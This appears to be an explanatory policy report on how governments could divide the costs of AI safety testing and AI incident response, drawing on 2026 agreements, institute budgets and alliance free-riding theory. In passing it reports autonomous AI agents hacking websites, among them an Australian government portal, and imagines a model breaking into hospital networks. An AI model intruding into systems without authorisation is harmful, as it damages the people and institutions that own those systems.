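# How states can share the costs of AI incident response and safety testing without binding quotas

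## What states would be paying for, and what they have agreed so far

Burden-sharing is how states divide the costs of dealing with a shared risk. Governments have argued about it for decades in defence, asylum policy and nuclear safety, and they now face it with advanced AI. The costs arise because a company builds a model in one state, people in many other states use it or suffer from it, and authorities in those other states may have to test the model or contain the harm it causes.

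AI is built in very few places, but the harm it causes spreads more widely. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. In 2026 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) from the American company OpenAI hacked into several websites, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists an Australian government data portal among them. Any money Australian officials spent on checking their systems afterwards was spent because of a model from another country.

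### Two services, two kinds of bill

Safety testing is the examination of an AI model for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or unintended behaviour, before or after release. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, do much of this work. The work is regular because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, release new ones every year. An institute can therefore estimate how many models it will examine and the staff and computing power it needs. If money runs short, the institute tests fewer models or tests them less thoroughly, and its funders can foresee this when they set the budget.

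Incident response can't be planned that way. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does, including when the system acts without authorisation. Responders have to find out what happened, cut off the system's access, warn others who may be exposed and repair the damage. A group of states might need none of this for a year, then spend more than its annual response budget in a fortnight. Nobody has time to negotiate shares during that fortnight, so unless the states have already agreed who pays, the state with the most urgent problem pays and tries to recover the money later.

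Testing and incident response also differ in whom they benefit. A sound test result is useful to every country where people will use the model. A response first helps the country whose networks are under attack, and then the neighbours to which the trouble might have spread. A finance ministry could reasonably agree to pay for testing but hesitate over response, which looks more like insurance because the country pays every year and may never need help.

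### The vocabulary of a shared bill

Most of the terms used here can be illustrated by a block of flats with a leaking roof. Burden-sharing is the way the owners split the roofer's bill. If the lease makes each owner pay in proportion to floor area, and the others can take a defaulter to court, each owner has a binding quota, which is a contribution whose size is set by a legally binding rule. (When a state pays such a quota in money to an international organisation, diplomats call it an assessed contribution.) If the owners merely agree at a meeting that larger flats ought to pay more, they have a non-binding principle, which is an agreed statement of how to divide the costs that gives nobody a legal duty to pay. If one owner then works out the amounts and circulates a note inviting £900 from the top flat and £600 from the basement, those figures are indicative shares. Indicative shares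 come from a formula, as many quotas do, but nobody legally owes them.

The lamp over the building's front steps is a public good because it lights the way even for people who didn't pay for it, and one person's use of the light leaves no less for the next. An owner who walks home by that lamp every evening but leaves the electricity bill to the neighbours is free-riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for while paying less than the benefit would justify. An owner who pays only one pound a year may still be free-riding. A veto is one participant's power to stop a decision, usually because the rule requires unanimity or consensus. If the lease requires every owner's signature before anyone installs a lift, the ground-floor owner, who will never use it, can veto it.

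These ideas apply fairly directly to AI. A published safety test is close to a public good, since a government that contributed nothing can read it and act on it. So is a public warning that a particular model has begun breaking into hospital networks. Suppose six states want to spend $100 million a year together on testing and incident response. With binding quotas, a treaty would fix what each state owes, and a state that did not pay would be in breach. With only a non-binding principle, the six might declare just that richer states ought to pay more. With indicative shares, they would publish a suggested contribution for each state, adding up to $100 million, and each government would then decide what to send.

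The governments that signed AI agreements in the autumn of 2026 stopped well short of any such figures.

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the annual United Nations meetings. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. The Dutch government published it a day later, so both dates are in use.

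The Finnish page lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission; two of the names are Finnish and one is the Commission's president. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. The difference could be due to a late signature, since the statement stayed open for endorsement, or to counting Finland twice. The absence of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India is undisputed (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026).

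The signatories call on companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. None of these requests is binding. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement does not set up an agency, thresholds or a compulsory testing regime, and governments would have to negotiate all three.

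The Call does not mention money, although two of its requests would be expensive. The signatories want countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A country without its own institute can get trusted evaluation only if another state does the work or somebody pays to build the capacity, and the Call does not specify who would do either. The proposed institution would also need a budget. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Members of that agency pay assessed contributions towards its regular budget, so an institution funded the same way would have binding quotas. Nothing in the Call suggests that its signatories have agreed to such quotas.

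### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, France brought governments and companies together to support a longer text. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), though other governments call it a declaration.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which appeared a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and so reaches nine. The Canadian page explains that the declaration remained open to new endorsements, which probably accounts for the three extra states, and the Dutch list is the better one to use. It also has nine companies: Anthropic,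 Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. (Canada's list has a tenth, Sakana AI, and four civil-society signatories.)

The United States, China and India are missing again, as are 15 of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control, including Germany and Australia. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the companies. The presence of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft still matters for testing, because a foreign institute may be able to get access to an American model through its developer even when the US government has signed nothing.

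The signatories' promises on testing are more concrete than anything in the Call. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards and tools, and point to the existing international network of AI safety institutes as a place to make results comparable. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company wide discretion.

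The declaration includes commitments to information sharing, reporting and early warning on incidents. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information on serious ones. On a standing arrangement, they recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". That could eventually lead to a cost-sharing scheme, but it is hardly a commitment to build one.

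No passage deals with how governments would divide the cost, though two come close. In one, developers undertake to work on internal governance with "adequate resources", which concerns their own spending. In the other, policy makers recognise the need for legal frameworks that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This concerns liability, or who compensates the victims once a court or a negotiation has established fault. The people who contain an incident in its first week must be paid long before then.

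The public repository makes the free-riding problem worse. The signatories have promised to publish something close to a public good, which states that haven't signed can use for free. Publishing may well be the right policy, since a dangerous model is dangerous to everyone, but the nine governments haven't settled which of them pays for what.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's content, but that it would never work without enforcement or "if there are no people to do the follow-ups". A cost-sharing agreement would not address his main complaint, the lack of industry regulation. But even a voluntary agreement could pay the follow-up staff if the contributions arrived.

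### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, have so far dealt with each other. After a three-day summit in Washington in late September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times. The White House described much the same outcome, but used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, instead of AI.

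The channel has only two parties, so it excludes every other state, including any third country where an incident happens. The governments also had not made clear what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder interviewed by AFP for the same article, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. By mid-November the mechanism was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

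Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, though swapping methods is a long way from testing a model together. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails"; KJZZ_PLACEHOLDER

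KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that no details had followed on their content, timing or application.

Bessent did report one substantive agreement between the two presidents, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions money. A hotline hardly raises the question of who pays, since each government can staff its own end, but the work that follows a call does raise it.

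### What the San Francisco Declaration covers

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that, according to the Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, concerns the supply chains behind AI. The signatories want to protect sensitive technologies from theft and smuggling, and to secure the ports, energy networks and communications that those supply chains rely on. The declared areas of work do not include testing models or responding to AI incidents, although an incident that disabled a port would concern the same governments.

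Tanner and colleagues describe a related US funding notice, issued in July 2026 under Pax Silica, the initiative that produced the declaration. It offers three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The money comes from the US budget alone.

The first-day Finnish list for the Call, the Dutch list for Paris and VOA's list for San Francisco show that the three groups overlap little.

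| Texts signed | States |
|---|---|
| Call and Paris | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Call and San Francisco | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris and San Francisco | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Call only | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye |
| Paris only | France, Sierra Leone |
| San Francisco only | India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea, United States |

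No state is on all three lists. The Netherlands may become the first, because a US official expected it to sign the San Francisco text, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

### Where negotiators meet next

As of late November, the G20 leaders' summit in Miami was due in December 2026. The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency after the summit, and Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 would bring the United States, China and India into talks with the main European signatories. It works by consensus, so each of them would have a veto.

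The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its second session in New York in May 2027, with all 193 member states invited. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the first session, while most others put safety first. Many governments may therefore arrive hoping for help with testing, and a cost-sharing proposal that only asks them to contribute will probably go badly. China is also building its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. An AI summit in Geneva is due in June 2027.

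## Estimating the cost of joint testing and incident response

None of the signed texts gives a cost for testing or early warning, so states that want to share the costs must first estimate the total. They should do this by listing the work required and adding up the cost of each part. If negotiators start from a round number instead, finance ministries will propose lower ones, and nobody will know which tests or night shifts would have to be cut as a result.

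### The cost items

Most of a testing budget goes on the scientists and engineers who run the tests. They need computing power to run the model. They also need a secure facility if the developer gives them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model. Developing the tests is a separate job, which can involve writing tasks that would reveal whether a model can break into a power company's network, for example, and building a realistic copy of such a network to try them on.

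For incident response, the group pays for standing capacity, meaning staff and equipment kept ready whether or not an incident occurs. The main item is a duty team that can respond at any hour. The team has to hold exercises with the authorities in each member state so that they have worked together before a real incident. The group also needs a surge reserve, money set aside for the extra costs of a particular incident, such as outside specialists and additional computing power.

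Some contributions may be made in kind, as staff, computing power, test tools or model access instead of money. They belong in the budget at the price the group would otherwise have paid, though that price can be hard to establish. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a new British AI biosecurity laboratory will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The value of those credits depends on prices that the two companies set themselves.

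### A price per post

IFP, a think tank in Washington, costed the US government's testing centre from the bottom up in 2026. It took a salary of $195,200 for a technical expert and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the institution's running costs, which gives about $350,000. It then added 10% for other overheads. On top of that sum it put another 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing power. The whole calculation is short:

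total budget ≈ number of posts × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ number of posts × $454,000

IFP estimated that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. By this formula, those budgets would pay for about 57 and 185 posts respectively.

The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US centre, gives a similar figure. It requests $16.05 million to create 34 posts at the centre, or $472,000 per post. The two figures agree partly by chance. NIST expects to fill the posts gradually, so in the first year the money would pay for only 25 person-years of work, at $642,000 each. Pay and benefits account for less than a third of NIST's request, and much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and communications, whereas staff are the main cost in IFP's model. Still, $450,000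 to $500,000 per post is a reasonable first estimate at American prices.

IFP's allowance for computing power is probably its weakest number, since it is only about 7% of the total. A group would need more if it had to run large models on its own machines because a developer would not run them for it.

At the same rate, a duty team with four seats staffed around the clock would cost about $9.5 million a year. The seats would be for an incident lead, a model analyst, a network specialist and someone to deal with the member governments. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 of them after leave and training, so each seat takes just over five people and the team needs 21. Putting half the seats on call at night would be cheaper, but the response would start later.

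### Set-up money and yearly money

Building a secure facility can cost more than running the whole operation for a year. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged US centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. It estimates that the centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

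The computer itself would be small. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for verifying and evaluating frontier models, while Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models. The difficulty is keeping out hackers who work for hostile states. FAS warns that neither existing data centres nor AI companies' own laboratories are secure enough, and that a new facility would take a long time to build.

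Spread over a five-year life, FAS's set-up figure would add $31–55 million to the facility's annual cost. A group of states could avoid much of that by using a secure site that a member already owns. FAS suggests that a US centre could similarly start in the Department of Energy's laboratories. Either way, the group should budget for set-up separately. Otherwise the budget will appear to fall sharply in the second year, and a state that paid generously at the start may present an ordinary contribution as a cut.

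### What states spend now

In a November 2026 commentary published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin put the yearly budget of the US centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. Official figures support both amounts, with qualifications.

The British figure fits last year's budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) listed £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, enough "to maintain current operations". Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, a rate that makes these budgets about $89 million and $81 million. The planned budget by November 2026 was therefore nearer $80 million than $90 million.

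In October 2026, the Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, that would raise the institute's annual budget to £100 million, though planners would need to check the actual schedule before relying on that figure.

The American $15 million includes $5 million of borrowed money. IFP explains that Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, and that the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years. Only the appropriation recurs, and the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

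The Trump administration has asked for more money for the centre, with NIST's request raising its funding from a base of $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and planning officials, puts the target at $28 million. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a July hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million, but he had already withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know what the centre would require.

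Depending on the source, Britain outspends the United States by a factor of six, eight or thirteen. Lee and Hedlin's figures give six because they include the American loan and the higher British budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives eight, the best of the three estimates because it compares recurring funding in both countries. Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024) gives thirteen by comparing £100 million for the British institute with $10 million for the American one. But CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank survey, describes the £100 million as initial investment, separate from the yearly funding. An American official could therefore easily rebut a negotiator who used Curl's comparison to argue that Washington should catch up.

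CFG's figures for other governments are from 2024 and cover different kinds of funding. The European Union's AI Office started with €46.5 million from existing budgets, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, so only part of its funding goes to testing. Canada allotted its institute C$50 million over five years. Singapore's body grew out of a research centre that had received a S$50 million set-up grant in 2022, and CFG could not tell how much of the grant remained. CFG found Japan's and France's funding unclear, and left South Korea and Australia out of its comparison because they had not yet announced enough detail. A group that includes any of these states, or India, should ask those members' finance ministries for current figures and for the share that goes to testing.

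| Body | Yearly money | One-off or multi-year money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million planned | Over £100 million at the start; £120 million more announced in October 2026 |
| US centre | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | $10 million loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| EU AI Office | | €46.5 million for set-up |
| Canadian institute | C$10 million on average | C$50 million over five years |
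| Singaporean institute | | S$50 million set-up grant to its predecessor in 2022 |

None of these budgets measures what a country spends on AI incidents. The British package that included the £120 million also gave £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million to a national cyber defence programme. A finance ministry may well count such spending as its contribution to incident response. The group has to decide beforehand whether to accept that, since most of the benefit stays in the country that spends the money.

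### What one evaluation costs, and why the cost rises

NIST's plans give a rough cost for testing one model. With $27 million, the US centre would publish eight evaluation reports in 2027, or $3.4 million per report. With only its base funding it would publish four, so the extra four would cost $4 million each.

However, the reports cover only a fraction of the centre's work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its appropriations for fiscal 2024 to 2026 and the whole loan add up to $40 million. Even if the centre had already spent all of that, evaluations would have cost less than $1 million each on average. That figure is too low for a group starting from nothing, because the American tests also involve experts from other agencies, whose salaries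 come from other budgets. A range of $1 million to $4 million is wide, but it is enough to show whether a proposed budget could cover five models a year or fifty.

The number of models is the most obvious pressure on costs. Lee and Hedlin cite a count from Stanford University's AI Index of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025. A group of states doesn't have to test them all, but needs someone who can decide which to skip.

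Testing each model also takes more labour than giving it a simple exam. A model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a long task, so evaluators have to try several set-ups to find out what the model can do. Then they have to read the results. IFP describes staff reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, or failed because the question was faulty. Without this work, an evaluator may certify a dangerous model as harmless.

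A prudent budget would fund test development every year. IFP expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which would let a centre move its engineers to other work. This seems optimistic, because a test stops being informative once every new model passes it, and IFP itself describes the models of spring 2026 as a significant jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also considers testing for hidden backdoors an open research problem.

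Pay and security also raise costs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the July hearing that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector. Developers often give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and some tests take place in classified settings. Staff who handle such models need vetting, and the machines need protection that an ordinary university laboratory doesn't have.

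### What states duplicate when they test alone

When two institutes test the same model separately, each pays to develop tests, negotiate access with the developer, secure a facility and work out the best scaffolding. Very little of this work depends on where the institute is. The country-specific parts are smaller, such as checking how a model behaves in the national language or whether it could attack a particular power grid.

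IFP estimates that a fully equipped US centre would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million on monitoring the field and running evaluations, before most overheads. Six states that each did all of this would spend $230 million a year. If they did it once, for $38 million, and each spent a hypothetical $2 million on local checks, the total would be $50 million. The real saving would be smaller, because a small state on its own would never build a full centre. It would rely on whatever the larger states published, or do without. Joint testing would give that state better information, but its finance ministry would see a new cost and no saving.

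Some duplication in testing is useful. The British and American institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and both examine American models. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. If the two governments had relied on the American institute alone, those weaknesses might have reached the public. A joint programme should therefore budget openly for a second team to repeat its most important tests.

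Joint work also saves no money if the members can't see the results. The US centre stopped publishing its assessments in the summer of 2026, so other governments have to repeat tests it may already have done. Classified findings cause the same problem permanently, and each state will keep paying for some secret testing of its own.

### Comparisons with existing organisations

Curl, a Harvard law student, reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations, grouped the organisations by function and estimated how much an AI organisation with each function would cost per year.

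| Function | Curl's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risk and responding to crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion |

Each range in the table spans a factor of ten, so a group can use it to judge whether it needs tens of millions or billions, but not much more. Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change runs on about $10 million a year because its scientists volunteer, and it publishes its main reports every five to seven years. An AI panel would have to report far more often and would probably have to pay its experts. Health fund budgets, by contrast, overstate the cost, since much of their money buys vaccines and equipment,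 while giving a poorer country access to an AI model can cost much less.

The table also has no row for testing models. The closest functions Curl lists are enforcement and crisis response. He uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as a reference for enforcement, but nuclear inspectors visit a limited number of known sites, whereas AI evaluators face a stream of new models from many developers. Several of Curl's functions might also fail for reasons that money can't fix, such as a state's unwillingness to give up control. His ranges are most useful for checking a budget that a group has already built from its own list of tasks.

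### An invented group of six states

The later steps use the earlier invented example of six states, here called A to F, that want to spend $100 million a year together. A has 50% of the group's combined GDP (gross domestic product, the yearly output of an economy), B has 20%, C 12%, D 10%, E 6% and F 2%. These percentages are not yet shares of the bill. The $100 million excludes set-up costs and each state's spending on secret tests for its own use.

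| Invented budget line | Per year | Core that must never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | $60 million | $30 million |
| Standing capacity | $25 million | $25 million |
| Surge reserve | $15 million | None |
| Total | $100 million | $55 million |

At IFP's rates, $60 million pays for about 132 posts, including their computing power and contractors. If each evaluation costs $1–4 million, the same sum would cover 15 to 60 evaluations a year. At $4 million each, the six could examine about a quarter as many models as American developers released in 2025, and they would have to concentrate on the most capable.

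About $9.5 million of the $25 million for standing capacity pays for the four-seat duty team. The other $15.5 million covers the secure site's running costs, the alert system, exercises in six countries and specialists on call.

The $15 million surge reserve is the hardest budget line to support with evidence, because nobody knows how many incidents will occur each year. Two hundred specialists working for six weeks would cost about $8 million at IFP's basic rate of $350,000 a year per specialist, and private contractors would charge more. The reserve could therefore fund the response to one serious incident of that size, but probably not two. It would not compensate victims or rebuild damaged systems.

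The group needs a core budget of $55 million. With less, it would have to dismiss the duty team or stop testing the most dangerous models. Curl argues that mandatory contributions should cover an organisation's core functions, but these six states have ruled out binding quotas and must protect the core budget some other way. The core budget excludes the reserve because the duty team can still work, with less help, in a year when the reserve is only half full.

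The halved testing budget in the core would pay for running existing tests on a few models but leave little for developing new tests. That might be tolerable for a year, but after two or three the group would be spending $30 million a year on tests no longer suited to new models.

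## Working out where free-riding will occur

The six invented states need $55 million a year to keep their core work going, and each will decide what to give by comparing its contribution with what it gets back. Suppose each state's benefit from testing is proportional to its GDP, and one more dollar of testing prevents $1.80 of harm across the six. The group should spend that dollar. But even A, which has half the group's GDP, would get back only $0.90 if it contributed the dollar, while B would get $0.36 and F less than $0.04, so no state will pay.

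If the dollar is worth $2.40 to the group instead, A gets back $1.20 and will pay even if the others give nothing. B would get back only $0.48 from a dollar of its own, and it gets the same $0.48 when A pays. B will therefore wait, even if its ministers agree completely with A about the dangers of AI.

Economists call the value of one more unit its marginal benefit, and the cost of that unit its marginal cost. A group gets the most out of a public good if it keeps spending until

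A's marginal benefit + B's + C's + D's + E's + F's = marginal cost

A state acting alone spends until its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. That benefit is smaller than the combined marginal benefit to all six states, so each state spends too little.

### How much testing would go unpaid

The first tests a group buys are worth more than the later ones, because a sensible institute starts with the most dangerous models. Suppose, still in the invented example, that the value of testing falls steadily as spending grows:

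value of the next dollar to the group = $3.00 − (spending in $ millions ÷ 30)

The next dollar is then worth $2.40 to the group after $18 million, $1.80 after $36 million and $1.00 after $60 million, so the $60 million the six have budgeted for testing is the right amount. But A gets only half of each dollar's value, so it stops at $30 million, where the next dollar is worth $2.00 to the group and $1.00 to A. B would start paying only if a dollar were worth $5.00 to the group, which it never is. A therefore pays $30 million, the other five pay nothing, and the group gets only the bare core of testing.

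The obvious remedy is to divide the whole $60 million by GDP, but the smaller states have good reason to resist it.

| Invented net gain per year | A pays $30 million alone | All six pay $60 million by GDP | A pays the first $30 million, all six split the next $30 million by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7.5 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| B to F together | $37.5 million | $30 million | $45 million |
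| Whole group | $45 million | $60 million | $60 million |

With a full split by GDP, the five smaller states do worse than when A pays alone, because they start paying for tests they used to get free. If the states share only the cost of the additional testing, all six gain, but A may object that it pays 75% of the bill for half the benefit. Many divisions between these two would also leave every state better off than when A pays alone, so the six can negotiate over which to adopt.

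### Why large allies tend to overpay

This reasoning comes from the study of military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which would each buy some defence if they stood alone. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis buys as much as it wants for itself. That is more than Little Atlantis would have bought, so Little Atlantis buys none. In a more realistic version, where a country's willingness to spend depends on how much it has already given up, the small ally pays something, but less than its share of the benefit.

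A large state can't easily use threats to stop free-riding. If A announced that it would stop testing until the others paid, A would lose more than anyone from carrying out the threat. It would also risk its own safety for fairly small contributions, while a small state that successfully holds out gains a lot for nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser thought appeals to fairness would fail too, because small allies underpay out of national interest, not a lack of moral fibre.

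They tested the theory on 1964 data from 14 NATO members, long before the alliance had a spending guideline. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. The pattern was looser between these extremes. Germany had the second-largest economy but ranked only sixth in the share of national product it spent. The rank correlation between the size of an economy and that share was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. This is statistically significant but leaves much of the variation to other causes. At the United Nations in 1961, larger members also paid a higher percentage of their assessed contributions (a correlation of 0.40 across 97 states), so a binding quota did not remove the problem.

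Olson and Zeckhauser's most useful evidence for a cost-sharing scheme is an exception to the pattern of large allies paying a disproportionate share. NATO's members paid for common depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, so each state paid part of the cost of every addition. In 1960, by their figures, the United States had about 63% of the allies' national income and 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of these common costs. The payment rule doesn't explain all of the difference. The facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, and the sums were small enough for a minor ally to buy some prestige cheaply.

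Fixed percentages work because they change what a state gets for its money. Suppose the six have spent $30 million and then agree to split every further dollar by GDP. When B adds a dollar, the others add four. The five dollars are worth about $10 to the group and $2 to B, so B gains by paying. Every state now wants the same total, $60 million. Without binding quotas, however, B gains even more if it keeps its dollar while the others add their four, so each state's contribution has to depend on what the others contribute.

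Later research on alliances is mixed. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88*, wrote that most studies of NATO and its Soviet-led rival, the Warsaw Pact, had linked allies' defence burdens to economic size. But researchers had rarely checked whether the same was true of states outside an alliance. If large countries spend more on defence even without allies, the correlation is weak evidence of free-riding. Economists who compared NATO members' burdens with their incomes also found little sign that small allies were exploiting large ones after 1967, though they found the pattern again after 2002. One explanation is that changes in strategy and weapons altered how much each ally benefited from its own forces.

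### What a state gains from its own testing

Portugal had the second-smallest economy in Olson and Zeckhauser's table but the second-heaviest defence burden. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a national purpose as well as the alliance. Economists call these two results joint products because one activity produces both a benefit for everybody and a benefit that only the state doing the work enjoys.

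Safety testing has joint products too. Everyone can use a published result, but the state that ran the test also gets trained staff, a working relationship with the developer and knowledge of weaknesses too sensitive to publish. It counts these private benefits in full when deciding whether to test. In the invented group, if a dollar of testing is worth $1.80 to the six members combined, A gets back 90 cents of each dollar it spends, so a private gain of ten cents would persuade it to pay. B would need 64 cents.

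Britain's institute has roughly eight times the recurring budget of the US centre, although the American economy is far larger. One reason may be that Britain hosts few frontier developers, and its institute gives officials a close view of American models that they could hardly get otherwise. Even allowing for the experts whom other US agencies lend to the centre, the gap is a good reason not to assume that the biggest economy will pay for everything.

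A group can deliberately create benefits that only contributors receive. Contributors could send staff to work in the joint laboratory, help choose which models it examines, or read the full results while everyone else gets a summary. The full results would then be a club good, meaning that members can share them without using them up and can withhold them from non-contributors. Urgent warnings should stay public, because a dangerous model in a non-member's hospital network can spread to members.

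Private benefits also lead states to direct the work towards national purposes. A state that tests mainly for its own knowledge may examine threats to its own power grid and keep the findings to itself. The US centre's unpublished assessments, for example, are useful only to Washington. The six should therefore count a national test as a contribution only if its results reach the other five. Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded from joint products that mistrust among allies can increase the total contributed, because allies who fear one another keep larger forces. Mistrust would be a poor way to raise money for AI testing, since mistrustful states would keep more results secret.

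### Four kinds of task and their remedies

Many public goods don't fit the assumption made so far, that every dollar counts equally whoever pays it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes goods whose benefit depends on the sum of all efforts from those whose benefit depends only on the smallest effort or only on the largest. Goods that must reach a minimum size to be useful are a fourth kind. All four occur in AI safety work.

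| Kind of task | What the group gets | AI case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Incident reports | Share the cost of each addition, and give the pooled reports only to states that report |
| Best single effort | The largest contribution | One deep evaluation of a model | Choose one institute and have the others help to pay |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Containment in the least prepared state | Richer states pay to equip that state |
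| Threshold | Nothing until contributions reach a minimum | A round-the-clock duty team | Pledges that fall due only if together they reach the minimum |

Incident reports come closest to the simple case of free-riding. Each report gives analysts another chance to notice that the same model has attacked targets in several countries. But reporting takes staff time and may embarrass the reporting state, so each government is tempted to send little and read what the others send. Even a voluntary group can impose a mild penalty by withholding the pooled reports from states that never contribute.

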